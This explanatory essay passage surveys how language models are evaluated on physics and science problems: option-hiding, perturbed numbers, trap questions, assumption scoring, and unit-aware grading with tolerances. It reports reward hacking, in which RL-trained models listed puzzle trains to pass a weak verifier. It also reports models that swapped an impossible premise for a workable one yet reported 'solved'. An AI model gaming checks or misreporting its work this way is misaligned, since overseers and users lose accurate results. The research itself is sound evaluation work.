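**Hiding the options.** A multiple-choice question lets a solver eliminate implausible options or choose the one nearest to a rough result. To measure how much this helps, Ran and colleagues used 670 four-option questions from an older benchmark, AtmosSci-Bench. They compared models' accuracy at choosing an option with their accuracy when the options were hidden and they had to write a program to calculate the answer.

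Gemini-3.1-Pro chose the right option 94.5% of the time, but its programs were right only 60.0% of the time. Some of the difference could come from blind guessing, so the researchers applied the standard correction for four options. If p is the observed accuracy, the corrected accuracy is

(p − ¼) / (1 − ¼),

which turns 94.5% into 92.7%. They also relaxed the tolerance for the programs from 5% to 20%, which raised 60.0% to 61.9%. That still left a gap of about 31 points. Across six models the gap ranged from 20 to 39 points.

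Faulty reference answers explain much of this gap. The questions came from 67 templates, and an audit found defects in 19 of them. When the reference answer is wrong, a program that calculates the right value is marked wrong, but a model choosing from a list may still pick the reference answer. Without the faulty templates, the gap was 12 to 27 points for the three models the researchers could compare. In some responses, the model calculated a value, wrote that it was not among the options, and chose the nearest one.

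Shortcuts account for only part of even this smaller gap. Some questions ask for several quantities, and a model that picks the right letter can get credit for all of them even if it would have calculated one wrongly. Writing a program also adds a task, though on AtmosCoder-Bench's own problems this changed capable models' accuracy by only about three points.

**Changing the numbers.** A model that has memorised a textbook's answer cannot use it if the numbers in the question change. Ran and colleagues made five new numerical versions of 346 of their problems and tested nine models in sixteen configurations, running most models both with and without extended reasoning. The change in accuracy from the original problems to the new versions ranged from a fall of 2.9 points to a rise of 2.6, and no change was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The researchers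 note that their sample could miss an advantage of less than about two points on the original problems.

This null result makes it unlikely that remembered answers raised these scores by much, but models can also remember methods. A model can apply a remembered textbook procedure to new numbers without understanding why it works. The free-fall solution to the block problem would also pass this test every time.

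The researchers did find that models recalled the answers to some individual problems. The answer to one problem was 680.5. When its numbers were changed, the correct answer became 741.3, but twelve configurations still gave 680.5. The researchers classed 12 of the 346 problems as leaked because at least two configurations solved each original and then repeated its answer for a changed version.

Memory matters more on some other tests. The Decoder reported on an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given only the first 60% of each question from MATH-500, a widely used set of mathematics problems. It reconstructed the rest of the question in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. A model can hardly do this unless the questions were in its training data.

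Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) used a similar test in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, on puzzles about trains. The model is told which trains go east and must find a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Some models simply listed the trains, with answers such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west". A program that checks only those trains accepts the list. The researchers caught this by testing the same output on the same puzzle with the trains and cars renamed. A general rule still works, but the list fails because no train is called train 0 any more.

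The researchers found 498 such shortcuts, 458 of them in the harder half of the puzzles. All came from models trained by reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Raising GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort increased its number of shortcuts from 0 to 32, and then to 84.

Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of the same model. The copy rewarded for passing the ordinary check listed trains increasingly often, but the copy that had to pass the check with new names did not learn to list them. This result supports a conjecture by Ren and colleagues that rewarding final answers encourages guessing and checking, although Helff and colleagues studied only one kind of logic puzzle.

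**Changing one condition.** Ran and colleagues also built 67 trap questions, in which a small change makes the usual method give a wrong answer. In one, the air gets 5 °C warmer for every 100 km to the east, and the model must calculate how fast a 20 m/s wind changes the local temperature. The original question has an east wind, which blows from the east and brings warmer air, so the answer is +0.001 °C per second. The trap changes this to an "eastward" wind, which blows towards the east and brings colder air, so the answer becomes −0.001 °C per second. Models gave the original answer in 8 of 27 attempts.

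The weakest configuration failed 36% of the traps whose original version it could solve, and the strongest failed 3%. The researchers think 3% is probably too low, because they kept a trap only if a leading model could solve it. The traps still caught methods that passed the test with new numbers.

Irrelevant information can have a similar effect. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that adding a red herring lowered models' accuracy on a graduate economics exam by about twelve points, although the correct answer stayed the same.

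**Requiring executed code.** A model may write down the right equation and then replace the calculation with a rough guess. One AtmosCoder-Bench problem asks for the diameter of a doubly charged particle that moves through an electric field as readily as a singly charged particle 100 nm across. The equation contains a correction that depends on the unknown diameter, so solving it takes repeated approximation. In one run without code, GPT-5.5 skipped this process and gave 178.7 nm. A program that used bisection gave 151.5 nm, close to the reference answer of 151.6 nm.

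Ren and colleagues would call bisection a shortcut if a question required an algebraic solution. This question has no algebraic solution, and it has only one answer because the relevant quantity falls steadily as the diameter grows.

A model that runs code to get an answer may still be recalling it, since it could write a program that just prints a remembered number. Ran and colleagues told models not to do this, but their grading program only compares the output with the reference answer. They did check their own reference programs, by searching them for typed-in answers and running them with altered inputs to see whether the output changed. The same checks would work on a model's program.

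### From accuracy to ability

Test results often lead people to conclude that a model can "reason" or "do physics". This conclusion needs several premises:

1. The model's final answers match the reference answers on most of the questions.
2. An answer that matches is correct.
3. The model would do about as well on new questions of the same kind.
4. A solver can rarely answer such questions correctly without the ability that the test targets.

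Therefore, the model has that ability.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a test score supports a larger conclusion only together with further assumptions, and that the whole argument can fail if any one step fails.

Faulty reference answers, such as those from the 19 defective templates in AtmosSci-Bench, weaken the second premise. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that are together sufficient for the third: the questions are independent of the model, they are independent random samples from one population, and there are enough of them. Training a model on the questions breaks the first condition. The null result with changed numbers supports the third premise for AtmosCoder-Bench, but Qwen can complete half-finished questions from MATH-500, which undermines the premise for that benchmark.

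Shortcuts cast doubt on the fourth premise, and adding questions or changing the numbers does not remove that doubt. If a model guessed the right formulas on a thousand new problems, its score could correctly predict its success on the next thousand without showing that the model can derive the formulas. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports a related result, in which models did very well when they only had to guess whether a proof was correct, but much worse when they had to justify their verdict. The gap was smaller for the best models, so the fourth premise may hold better for some models than for others on the same test.

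Psychologists call the wider issue construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about what the test is meant to measure. The paper reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring and only 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity.

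Correlations between test scores provide one kind of evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on two mathematics tests should correlate more with each other than with scores on geography or history trivia. If they don't, the tests may be measuring some general skill at benchmarks. Correlations can't show whether a model derived its answers or used shortcuts that work on both mathematics tests, so someone has to read the solutions or change the questions to find out.

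Freiesleben and Zezulka defend trusting only the ranking of models, not their absolute scores, on ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition. When other researchers rebuilt the test with new images, models scored 11% to 14% lower but stayed in the same order. Rankings are less reliable for claims about a particular ability, as the reversal of GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K3 shows.

### Guessing and checking as a scientific skill

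Scientists also guess. A chemist may recognise a compound before testing for it, and a mathematician may spot a pattern long before anyone proves it. On this view, a model that finds an answer and checks it has done real scientific work, and a grader who rejects the solution is enforcing a classroom rule. Someone who needs the six primes also has little reason to care how the model found them.

The results of Ren and colleagues partly support this objection. Their figures for Claude Opus 4.7 imply that about 43% of its shortcut solutions had correct answers, compared with 42% of its other solutions. The model may have used shortcuts on different problems, so this doesn't show that guessing works as well as deriving, but guessing was clearly of some use. Valuable work also doesn't always need a new method. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes AI contributions to research mathematics as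 highly significant, while noting that those made up to July 2026 had applied known techniques.

Ren and colleagues answer that whether a solution is a hack depends on what the question is meant to test. Remembering the answer is the right method on questions that test knowledge, and they advise against using their measures there. An early version of their judge flagged 75.5% of solutions on one such set. A shortcut is therefore not always a fault. A low DAA also shows little about whether a model is useful, since a researcher may want a model that searches well.

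The objection is weaker when the check leaves other answers open. A check justifies an answer if the candidate meets every condition and nothing else could. There are several ways to show this:

- A theorem may guarantee that there is only one answer, as with the prime factors of N.
- The solver may test every possible candidate, or exclude the rivals by calculation, as in the solution that identified an iron salt.
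- The solver may find as many answers as there can be. Trying x = 1, 2 and 3 in x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 0 shows that all three are solutions, and a cubic equation has at most three.

If the question requires only *a* solution, one working candidate is enough. The thallium solution meets none of these standards, because it checks only one salt when the task is to identify the salt.

The solver must also actually carry out the check. In one solution that Ren and colleagues collected, a model claimed to have verified exhaustively that a number was prime. The early judge accepted this, but a human expert did the arithmetic and found that it is 23² × 1867.

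## Assumptions that are unstated or wrong

A model can derive its answer without guessing or searching and still start from a premise that is false or unstated. *Making expert processes visible* (Verostek, Griston and colleagues, 2022) uses "assumption" to mean a feature of a simplified description that researchers take for granted. The 11 theoretical physicists interviewed for the paper made assumptions at every stage of a project, including when they set its direction and when they looked for mistakes. Textbook authors usually make most of these assumptions for the student, for example by writing "frictionless", but they rarely list them all.

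A grader has to distinguish four cases:

| Kind of assumption | Example on the slope | Must the solver state it? |
|---|---|---|
| The question supplies it | The slope has no friction | No, but the solution has to respect it |
| It is standard | Gravity is equally strong all the way down | No |
| The question leaves it open and the answer depends on it | The object slides and does not roll | Yes |
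| It is false but harmless here | The slope is at 45 degrees, when it is really at 30 | It is an error, but the speed is still right |

### Replacing the assumption

A grader can test whether the solver needed to state an assumption by replacing it with a reasonable alternative and solving the problem again. If the answer changes by more than the permitted error, the solver needed to state the assumption, unless the question already supplied it.

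Suppose the question says only that "an object" starts from rest 5 m above the bottom of a slope. A solver who silently assumes that it slides without friction gets 9.9 m/s. But the object could be a solid ball that rolls without slipping, in which case some of the potential energy goes into making it spin:

mgh = ½mv² + ½Iω².

Here ω is the rate of rotation and I is the moment of inertia, which measures how hard the ball is to spin. For a solid ball of radius r, I = ⅖mr², and rolling without slipping means that ω = v/r. The last term is therefore ⅕mv², so

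v² = 10gh/7 = 70 m²/s², and v = 8.4 m/s.

A solid rolling ball is 15% slower than the sliding block, so the solver must state that the block slides without friction. The ball's mass and radius cancel, so the solver can leave them out. But a thin hollow ball would reach only 7.7 m/s, so a solver who assumes a rolling ball must also say that it is solid.

The test gives a different result for the strength of gravity, which varies from about 9.78 m/s² at the equator to 9.83 m/s² at the poles, because both values give 9.9 m/s. Lunar gravity would give 4.0 m/s, but no sensible reader would take the question to be about the Moon. The test therefore depends on judging which assumptions are reasonable. For instance, air resistance would noticeably slow a block of polystyrene, but physics students learn to ignore it in exercises like this one.

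In the fourth case, the answer can be independent of an assumption even when the written argument depends on it. A solver who misreads the angle as 45 degrees gets an acceleration of 6.9 m/s² and a distance of 7.1 m, which again give 9.9 m/s. Correcting the angle doesn't change the speed, but the written solution depends on the false angle because it calculates the speed from two wrong numbers. If the solver had used conservation of energy and mentioned 45 degrees only in passing, the argument would still be sound. Misreading the angle would make an answer about the time of descent wrong, giving 1.4 seconds instead of 2.0.

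### When several answers are right

Some questions have more than one defensible answer because they leave out information that solvers can fill in differently. Patera and Abeyaratne (2025), in *An N-Plus-1 GPT Agency for Critical Solution of Mechanical Engineering Analysis Problems*, call this step "data completion". One of their examples asks for the greatest weight that a walking cane can safely support, which depends on how the hand and the floor hold the ends of the cane. By the standard buckling formula, a cane clamped at one end and free at the other buckles under a quarter of the load it would take if both ends were held in place but free to pivot.

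If the question asks for a "conservative" estimate, Patera and Abeyaratne want the solver to choose the conditions that give the smallest load, and they would deduct points for any other choice. If the question doesn't include that word, they would give full marks for any justified choice, and they think a solution that recognises the alternatives deserves extra credit.

A grader who compares answers with a single number can't accept more than one reading of an ambiguous problem. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of theoretical physics research, uses a more flexible rule. One of its problems asks for derivatives "with respect to N", which in context could also mean with respect to the logarithm of N. The graders accepted either reading if the solution stated which one it used and kept to it.

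### When the question is at fault

Most benchmarks give each question only one reference answer, which can depend on an assumption the question doesn't state. Yeadon and colleagues found such a case among the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It uses Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a part to the number of cycles of that stress the part can bear before it breaks. To get a number, the solver must assume a maximum number of cycles. The reference answer uses 10⁷, but Yeadon and colleagues point out that 10⁶ is an equally standard choice.

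A wider numerical tolerance would not solve this problem. Basquin's law has the form σ = AN⁻ᵇ, where σ is the stress, N is the number of cycles, and A and b are material constants. If b is 0.1, a part withstands 26% more stress for 10⁶ cycles than for 10⁷. If the reference answer assumes 10⁷, a model that chooses 10⁶ gets no marks even if its reasoning is perfect, while one that assumes 10⁷ without saying so gets full marks, although it never ruled out 10⁶.

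*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, a Yale-led audit from September 2026 by Ansari, Sun and colleagues, gives an even clearer example. A multiple-choice question asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector, but gives neither a distance nor a speed. The options are 330, 66 and 33 nanoseconds. GPT-5.6-Sol replied that the question didn't give enough information to determine the answer, and the grading program marked it wrong because the reference answer is 33. A model that picked 33 would have been marked correct, even though nothing in the question could justify that choice.

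Ansari and colleagues audited six physics benchmarks, with faculty members and graduate researchers as reviewers. They sorted apparent mistakes by models into three categories:

- **Model error:** the question is well posed and the reference answer is right, but the model's answer is wrong.
- **Grader error:** the model's answer is right, but the grader rejects it, usually because it looks different. One program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity.
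- **Benchmark error:** the question or the reference answer is faulty.

A missing assumption counts as a benchmark error if the intended answer depends on it and a reader can't infer it unambiguously from the question. A question can therefore leave out the strength of gravity, but not whether an object slides or rolls.

Three of the benchmarks, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, take their problems from public sources such as textbooks and exams. Reviewers examined 152 rejected answers from these three and attributed 91 of the rejections to grader errors, 57 to benchmark errors and four to model errors. Missing assumptions can explain only some of the 57, since benchmark errors also include wrong reference answers and contradictory conditions.

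The researchers then corrected the grading and repaired or removed the faulty questions. The table gives GPT-5.6-Sol's average score per attempt before and after these changes. HLE-Physics is the set of text-only physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and CMT-Benchmark covers the theory of solids and other condensed matter.

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Original score | Corrected score |
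|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

These increases have different causes. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, most of the increase came from replacing a grading program that rejected equivalent formulas. On HLE-Physics, the reviewers removed 86 questions, all from the 98 that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in a separate run. If the number of right answers stayed at about 95.5, the removals alone would raise the score from 47.3% of 202 questions to 82% of 116. The removals may all have been justified, but nobody checked the 104 questions that the model had passed for similar faults.

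CritPt shows how often a model can supply a missing assumption by itself. Experts spent an average of more than 40 hours reviewing each of its challenges before release, according to Epoch AI. The Yale-led reviewers still found faults in 21 of the 56 they examined. They had no access to the official answers, so they worked out their own. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% against these answers before anyone repaired a question. Even if it solved all 35 sound questions every time, it must have matched the reviewers' answers in more than half of its attempts at the 21 faulty ones. The audit compared final answers, so it doesn't show whether the model stated its assumptions.

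A question in CMT-Benchmark about the quantum Ising model left out conditions needed to answer it. In this model, magnetic spins tend to line up with their neighbours while a field of strength h disturbs them. The question asked which of four statements were true, one being that the energy needed to excite the system vanishes at h = 1. This is true of a one-dimensional chain if the formula counts each pair of neighbours once, but the question specified neither the dimension nor how pairs were counted. The expert added both conditions and clarified two other statements, and the reference answer changed from "a and c" to "a, b and c". Other repairs settled a convention, such as a choice between two definitions of spin that changed an energy by a factor of four.

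It is sometimes unclear whether the benchmark or the model is at fault. On the four benchmarks other than CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, two people independently reviewed 196 of the 250 rejected answers and disagreed about 56. In 19 of these disagreements, one reviewer blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the model. A third review settled each dispute. All the reviewers on these four benchmarks also saw a preliminary AI-written review, which could have steered them towards the same verdict.

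The audit also can't show how often the model reaches a correct answer through flawed reasoning. On those four benchmarks, reviewers looked only at answers that the original grader had marked wrong, and left 252 accepted answers unexamined. They checked all of CMT-Benchmark and 56 of the 70 CritPt questions whether or not the model had passed them, but judged the model by its final answer. The corrected scores are good evidence that GPT-5.6-Sol usually gets well-posed physics questions right, but not that its arguments are sound.

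### False assumptions on sound questions

Models also make bad assumptions when the question is not at fault. Ansari and colleagues examined 45 of the retained questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts. In one, a projectile explodes in flight. All four attempts used the rule that the fragments' centre of mass continues along the original path, and applied it to their landing points. But the rule describes the fragments' positions at a single instant, and they can land at different times.

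If the fragments happened to land at the same time, the same argument would give the right answer. A benchmark with only that version of the problem would give full marks to a solver that ignored timing. This is similar to neglecting preconditions in mathematics.

A stated assumption can still be wrong, but a reader can at least see and challenge it. In a CritPt question about how particles respond to light, certain parameters could be complex numbers. One attempt stated the assumption that they were real, which removed contributions that could change the sign of the result. The other three attempts also left out the complex part, but did not say so.

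### Premises that cannot be true

A question can also contain an impossible assumption. For *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair is sound, and the other differs by a single value or premise that makes the situation physically impossible. They gave the problems to 14 models, which had to end each reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". The initial prompts did not warn the models that a problem might be flawed.

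In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. The loads make the left end of the beam rise by 3.49 mm. In the impossible version, a gauge shows that this end has moved *down* by 2.84 mm. The replies differed in an instructive way:

- GPT-6-Astra reported the contradiction and answered "cannot solve".
- Claude Fable 5.1 noted the contradiction, ignored the gauge, gave the solution for a beam that lifts, and reported "solved".
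- Claude Sonnet 5 took the gauge reading as confirmation that the beam stayed in contact with the bed.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 built its answer on the gauge reading.

Three recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject an impossible problem in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of the 12, the model stated the flaw, replaced the impossible premise with a workable one and still reported the original problem as solved. In five of these replies, the model disclosed the change only in its prose, not in the field meant for its reasons. Software that reads only the status or the number would miss the change. AI raters classified the replies, and no human validated the classification, but Yang and Wang also checked that the numbers fitted the repaired problems.

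Noticing a bad premise seems a partly separate skill from solving a problem. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 ordinary problems in the harder part of the test and rejected 28 of the 30 impossible ones. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 but rejected only 7.

Yang and Wang retested four models, replacing the status "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking the models to name and explain any defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer sound ones.

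### Scoring the assumptions themselves

Graders can score a solution's assumptions separately. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues, June 2026) does this for EngVQA, a benchmark of 696 engineering problems, many with diagrams. The solver must list its assumptions in their own section, with a one-line justification for each. A judge model then checks whether each assumption is valid and justified, whether the list is complete, and whether anything listed contradicts the question.

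The section starts with ten points and loses some for each error:

| Penalty | Invalid or poorly justified assumption | Missing or contradictory assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The justification is slightly imprecise | A minor assumption is missing that doesn't strictly affect the mathematics |
| 4 | The solver justifies a simplification poorly | An important assumption is missing that the chosen equations require |
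| 7 | An invalid assumption changes the approach | An assumption contradicts the data in the question |
| 10 | The assumption leads to completely wrong physics | The assumptions contradict the whole set-up |

If the penalties total more than ten, the score is zero. An assumption that contradicts the question or makes the physical description invalid also caps the score at four. The cap rarely matters, because a seven-point penalty already leaves only three.

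On this scale, a solver who treats a ball as a sliding block when the question says it rolls would get three out of ten. A solver who correctly guesses that an unspecified object slides, but doesn't say so, would probably get six.

Wasiq and colleagues give a similar example of a four-point error. In a problem about a gas in a cylinder, the model did not state that the surroundings were large, an assumption it needed to simplify the formula for heat radiation. Large surroundings absorb almost all the radiation that reaches them, so only the cylinder's surface matters. The substitution test supports a penalty here, because the heat flow would be 17% smaller if the surroundings fitted closely around the cylinder and both surfaces emitted 80% as much as a perfect radiator.

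Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 7.9 out of 10 for its assumptions, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model, averaged 5.9. Both scored lower for their calculations, at 4.3 and 2.3, so assumptions were not the main weakness of either model. They were a bigger problem in some subjects than in others. In a pilot study, wrong or unjustified assumptions appeared 31 times in solutions about heat and mass transfer, particularly where a model confused a steady process with a changing one.

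These scores depend on the judge's instructions, which have two flaws. The solver's prompt asks for only two to four key assumptions, but the judge deducts points for any missing assumption. The judge's instructions also include a worked example in which a student wrongly neglects convection, the heat that moving air carries away. The sample verdict criticises the student for assuming "isothermal walls", an assumption the student never made. This could lead the judge to report errors that are not there, although the researchers did not test for that.

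The comparison with human graders doesn't settle whether the judge's scores are accurate. Nine students each assessed four solutions. They first marked each step as correct or incorrect without seeing the judge's verdict, then adjusted the judge's scores by no more than two points in either direction. The reported correlation of 0.975 is between the judge's original scores and the adjusted ones, so it was almost inevitably high. It doesn't use the marks the students gave before seeing the verdict.

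Simpler rubrics use a single scale. *ClimAgent* (2026), a system for analysing climate data, has a judge give up to ten points based on whether the assumptions are clearly explained and reasonable, and whether the solution considers their impact. Considering their impact is close to carrying out the substitution test. The scale runs only from "completely unreasonable" to "very reasonable", so it doesn't specify how to score a sensible assumption that the solver left unexplained. *StatABench* (2026), a benchmark of statistical analysis, uses the same scale, and its sample verdict gives 3 points to assumptions that are "not clear enough".

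A rubric that doesn't test a response's assumptions can reward the wrong response. *RubricBench* (2026) describes a case in which one response acknowledged that information was missing, while another made up figures, such as a rate of 3%, and calculated correctly from them. The second response failed a human-written rubric because its assumptions were fabricated, but it passed a model-written rubric that covered only the calculation.

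All of these graders need the solver to write down its assumptions. *Solver Agent* (2026), a system for theoretical physics calculations, must record its interpretation of the problem, its definitions and the range over which its results should hold before it derives anything. Each later step that depends on one of these choices refers back to it, so a researcher can trace what would change if the choice were different. But the system may make a choice without recognising it, which leaves no entry to check.

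Comparing several independent solutions can reveal some of these hidden choices. Patera and Abeyaratne run the same model several times and have another copy compare the results, partly to find different readings of the problem. This works only if the solutions differ. All four of GPT-5.6-Sol's attempts at the exploding-projectile problem made the same false assumption, so comparing them would not have exposed it.

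## Units, conventions and numerical tolerance

The sliding block reaches the bottom of the slope at 9.9 m/s, which equals 35.6 km/h or 32.5 feet per second. A grader that compared only the numbers would accept "9.9 km/h", which is too slow by a factor of 3.6, and reject "35.6 km/h", which is correct.

### How a unit-aware grader works

In a public example from MedPhysBench, the benchmark of hospital physics by Nusrat, the reference answer is 1.018 centigray per monitor unit. The gray is a unit of absorbed radiation, equal to one joule per kilogram, and monitor units are the counts by which a treatment machine measures out its beam. Suppose a model's marked box contains "D = 10.2 mGy/MU". The grading program then works as follows:

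1. *Parse.* It takes whatever follows the last equals sign and separates the value, 10.2, from the unit, milligray per monitor unit.
2. *Convert.* One centigray is 10 milligray, so the answer becomes 1.02 centigray per monitor unit.
3. *Compare.* The answer differs from the reference by 0.002. The tolerance is 0.5% of 1.018, or about 0.005, so the answer passes.

Parsing is difficult because models write the same answer in many ways. An early version of the program misgraded "2.956 mm Al", in which "Al" names the material, aluminium. A pilot run exposed four defects in the benchmark, three of them in how the program read answers. Similar parsing faults caused graders in the Yale-led audit to reject correct formulas. In separate tests, Nusrat's program accepted all 7,334 correct values given in an equivalent unit and rejected all 8,234 given in an incompatible one.

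Conversion also needs some knowledge of physics. The gray and the sievert both equal one joule per kilogram, but the gray measures the radiation energy absorbed and the sievert measures the expected harm. One gray of X-rays counts as one sievert, while one gray of alpha particles, which do more damage, counts as 20. A program that looked only at joules and kilograms would treat the two units as interchangeable. Nusrat's program treats them as different quantities, so an answer in sieverts fails if the question asks for grays.

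A correct number with the correct unit can still be for the wrong quantity. In another public example, one session of radiotherapy takes 307.7 monitor units, so the full course of 30 sessions takes 9,231. Both figures are correct and have the same unit. Nusrat planted this kind of error in a few questions that asked models to check a colleague's result, but realised after the tests that those prompts did not specify which quantity the colleague was reporting.

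### A unit mistake that leaves the answer right

Suppose two solvers calculate the heat needed to warm 2 kg of water from 20 °C to 60 °C. The formula is Q = mcΔT, where m is the mass, c is 4,186 joules per kilogram per kelvin and ΔT is the change in temperature. The first solver correctly converts both temperatures to kelvin and gets 333.15 − 293.15 = 40 K. The second mistakes the temperatures for 20 K and 60 K and also gets 40 K. Both answer 335 kJ. The mistake doesn't change the answer because a kelvin is the same size as a Celsius degree, so the offset of 273.15 cancels in the subtraction.

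Now suppose the question asks how much more power a surface radiates at 60 °C than at 20 °C. Radiated power is proportional to the fourth power of the absolute temperature, so the offset no longer cancels:

- in kelvin: (333.15 / 293.15)⁴ = 1.67
- in Celsius: (60 / 20)⁴ = 81

Checking the answer's unit reveals no error in either problem, because the heat is in joules and the power ratio is correctly a pure number. Only the comparison with the reference value exposes the mistake, and only in the second problem.

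The beam calibrations in MedPhysBench contain a similar ratio. The solver must multiply a detector's reading by (273.2 + T) / (273.2 + 22) to correct for the air temperature T, in Celsius. A solver who forgets to convert to kelvin multiplies by T / 22 instead. If the room is at 24.1 °C, this makes the dose 8.8% too high, and the grader rejects it. At 22.1 °C the dose is only 0.4% too high, which is within the 0.5% tolerance, and at exactly 22 °C the two formulas agree. Nusrat simulated this mistake on many versions of the problem and found that it was detectable from the final number in about 95% of them.

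### What dimensional analysis can catch

Dimensional analysis checks whether an equation relates the right kinds of quantity. Every quantity in mechanics has dimensions built from length (L), mass (M) and time (T); speed, for example, has dimensions L/T. Both sides of an equation must have the same dimensions, and so must any terms added together. The argument of a logarithm, exponential or sine must be a pure number.

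The method can even produce part of an answer. Suppose the block's final speed depends only on its mass m, gravity g and the starting height h, so that v = k mᵃ gᵇ hᶜ, where k is a pure number. The dimensions must satisfy

L T⁻¹ = Mᵃ Lᵇ⁺ᶜ T⁻²ᵇ,

which requires a = 0, b = ½ and c = ½. Therefore v = k√(gh).

This rules out v = 2gh, which has the dimensions of a speed squared, and it shows that the mass can't matter. But it doesn't determine k, whose correct value is √2. A solver who leaves out the 2 gets v = √(gh) = 7.0 m/s, which has the right dimensions. So does the 14 m/s that comes from using the length of the slope, 10 m, instead of its height. A wrong sign also passes, as does a missing sin θ, because the sine of an angle is a pure number. The free-fall argument gives the right speed but the wrong time of descent, and both pass for the same reason.

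Comparing dimensions can reveal a gap in a model's reasoning without the need to redo the calculation. One problem in *PHYRD*, a benchmark of theoretical physics research, asked for the energy of a vibrating string. Qwen3.7-Max found the right frequencies, then wrote that the energy was their sum. The frequencies in this problem are pure numbers, but energy has dimensions of one over length in units where the speed of light and Planck's constant both equal 1, so the model had left out a conversion factor. However, dimensional analysis in these units cannot detect a missing factor of the speed of light.

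Nusrat listed 97 mistakes that a physicist could make in these calculations, programmed each one, and computed the wrong answer for 500 versions of each relevant problem to see which mistakes can be detected from the final number. Dimensional analysis would miss every mistake in the following selection.

| Simulated mistake | Share of wrong answers outside the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Reading centigray as gray | 100% |
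| Using the wrong sign in the quadratic formula | 100% |
| Omitting π when calculating a patient's effective diameter | 100% |
| Omitting ln 2 when calculating radioactive decay | 93–100% |
| Reading minutes as decimals of an hour, in the hardest decay problems | 9% |
| Omitting a correction for the polarity of the detector's voltage | 0% |

Comparing numbers is therefore much better than checking dimensions at finding missing constants and wrong signs, but it fails when the mistake is small. A solver who writes the unit beside every number has a good chance of noticing the slip between centigray and gray, but writing units would not help with noticing a mistake in the polarity correction, which is a pure number close to one.

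### How a tolerance hides wrong physics

Graders need a tolerance because solvers round their numbers. Nusrat derived a tolerance for each problem type and level from a sample of 300 problems. A program randomly changed each problem's decimal inputs by up to 0.05%, 20 times over, and recorded the largest change in the answer. For beam calibration, this change was no more than 0.25% in 99% of the problems. Rounding the final answer could add another 0.05%, and the tightest option on Nusrat's list that covered the 0.3% total was 0.5%.

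A tolerance chosen this way is just wide enough for honest rounding, but it also admits any error in the physics that is equally small. With a wider tolerance, such as the 5% that Ran and colleagues use, the errors can be quite serious. Take the momentum of a fast particle. The correct formula is

p = γmv, where γ = 1 / √(1 − v²/c²)

and c is the speed of light. Classical mechanics leaves out γ, so it gives only a fraction √(1 − v²/c²) of the true momentum:

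- at 0.3 of the speed of light, √0.91 = 0.954, so the classical value is 4.6% too low and passes a 5% test
- at 0.5 of the speed of light, √0.75 = 0.866, so it is 13% too low and fails

The classical formula passes the 5% test up to 0.31 of the speed of light. A 1% tolerance would lower that limit to 0.14. Asking for a different quantity can also catch the mistake. At 0.3 of the speed of light, the classical kinetic energy, ½mv², is 6.8% below the true value, (γ − 1)mc², and fails the 5% test.

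Using the classical momentum formula, p = mv, can be acceptable at 0.3 of the speed of light. Every approximation holds over a range of conditions, called its regime, and the limits of that range depend on the accuracy required. A solver can justify the answer by working out that the formula is 4.6% low at this speed and noting that the tolerance is 5%. One who treats the formula as exact reaches the same number without justifying it.

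Small errors can also offset each other. GPT-6 Luna passed 7 of the 20 hardest beam calibrations in MedPhysBench, but 4 of those 7 solutions contained the same two mistakes. The model used a detector formula for a continuous beam when the beam was pulsed, which lowered the calculated dose. It also got an equation for beam quality wrong, which raised the calculated dose. Nusrat recreated these mistakes on ten public problems. Solutions with only the detector mistake failed on five problems, and those with only the beam quality mistake failed on all ten. Solutions with both mistakes passed on as many as seven, depending on the size of the beam quality error.

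A tolerance is also easier to meet when the correct answers are similar. The correct outputs in these calibrations vary so little that a program that always gave the same number would pass 29% of the hardest ones.

### Checking a result with and without the working

Nusrat also tested whether models can find mistakes in someone else's calculation. Each model received the inputs to a problem and either a colleague's full worksheet or only the colleague's final result, and had to decide whether the calculation was correct. Half of the calculations were correct, and each of the others contained one planted error large enough to push the result outside the tolerance. A false alarm here means that the model called a correct calculation wrong.

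| Model | Errors detected, with worksheet | False alarms, with worksheet | Errors detected, result only | False alarms, result only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 1% | 97% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99% | 1% | 99% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 90% | 3% | 95% | 12% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83% | 5% | 97% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82% | 5% | 96% | 39% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 96% | 67% | 90% | 85% |

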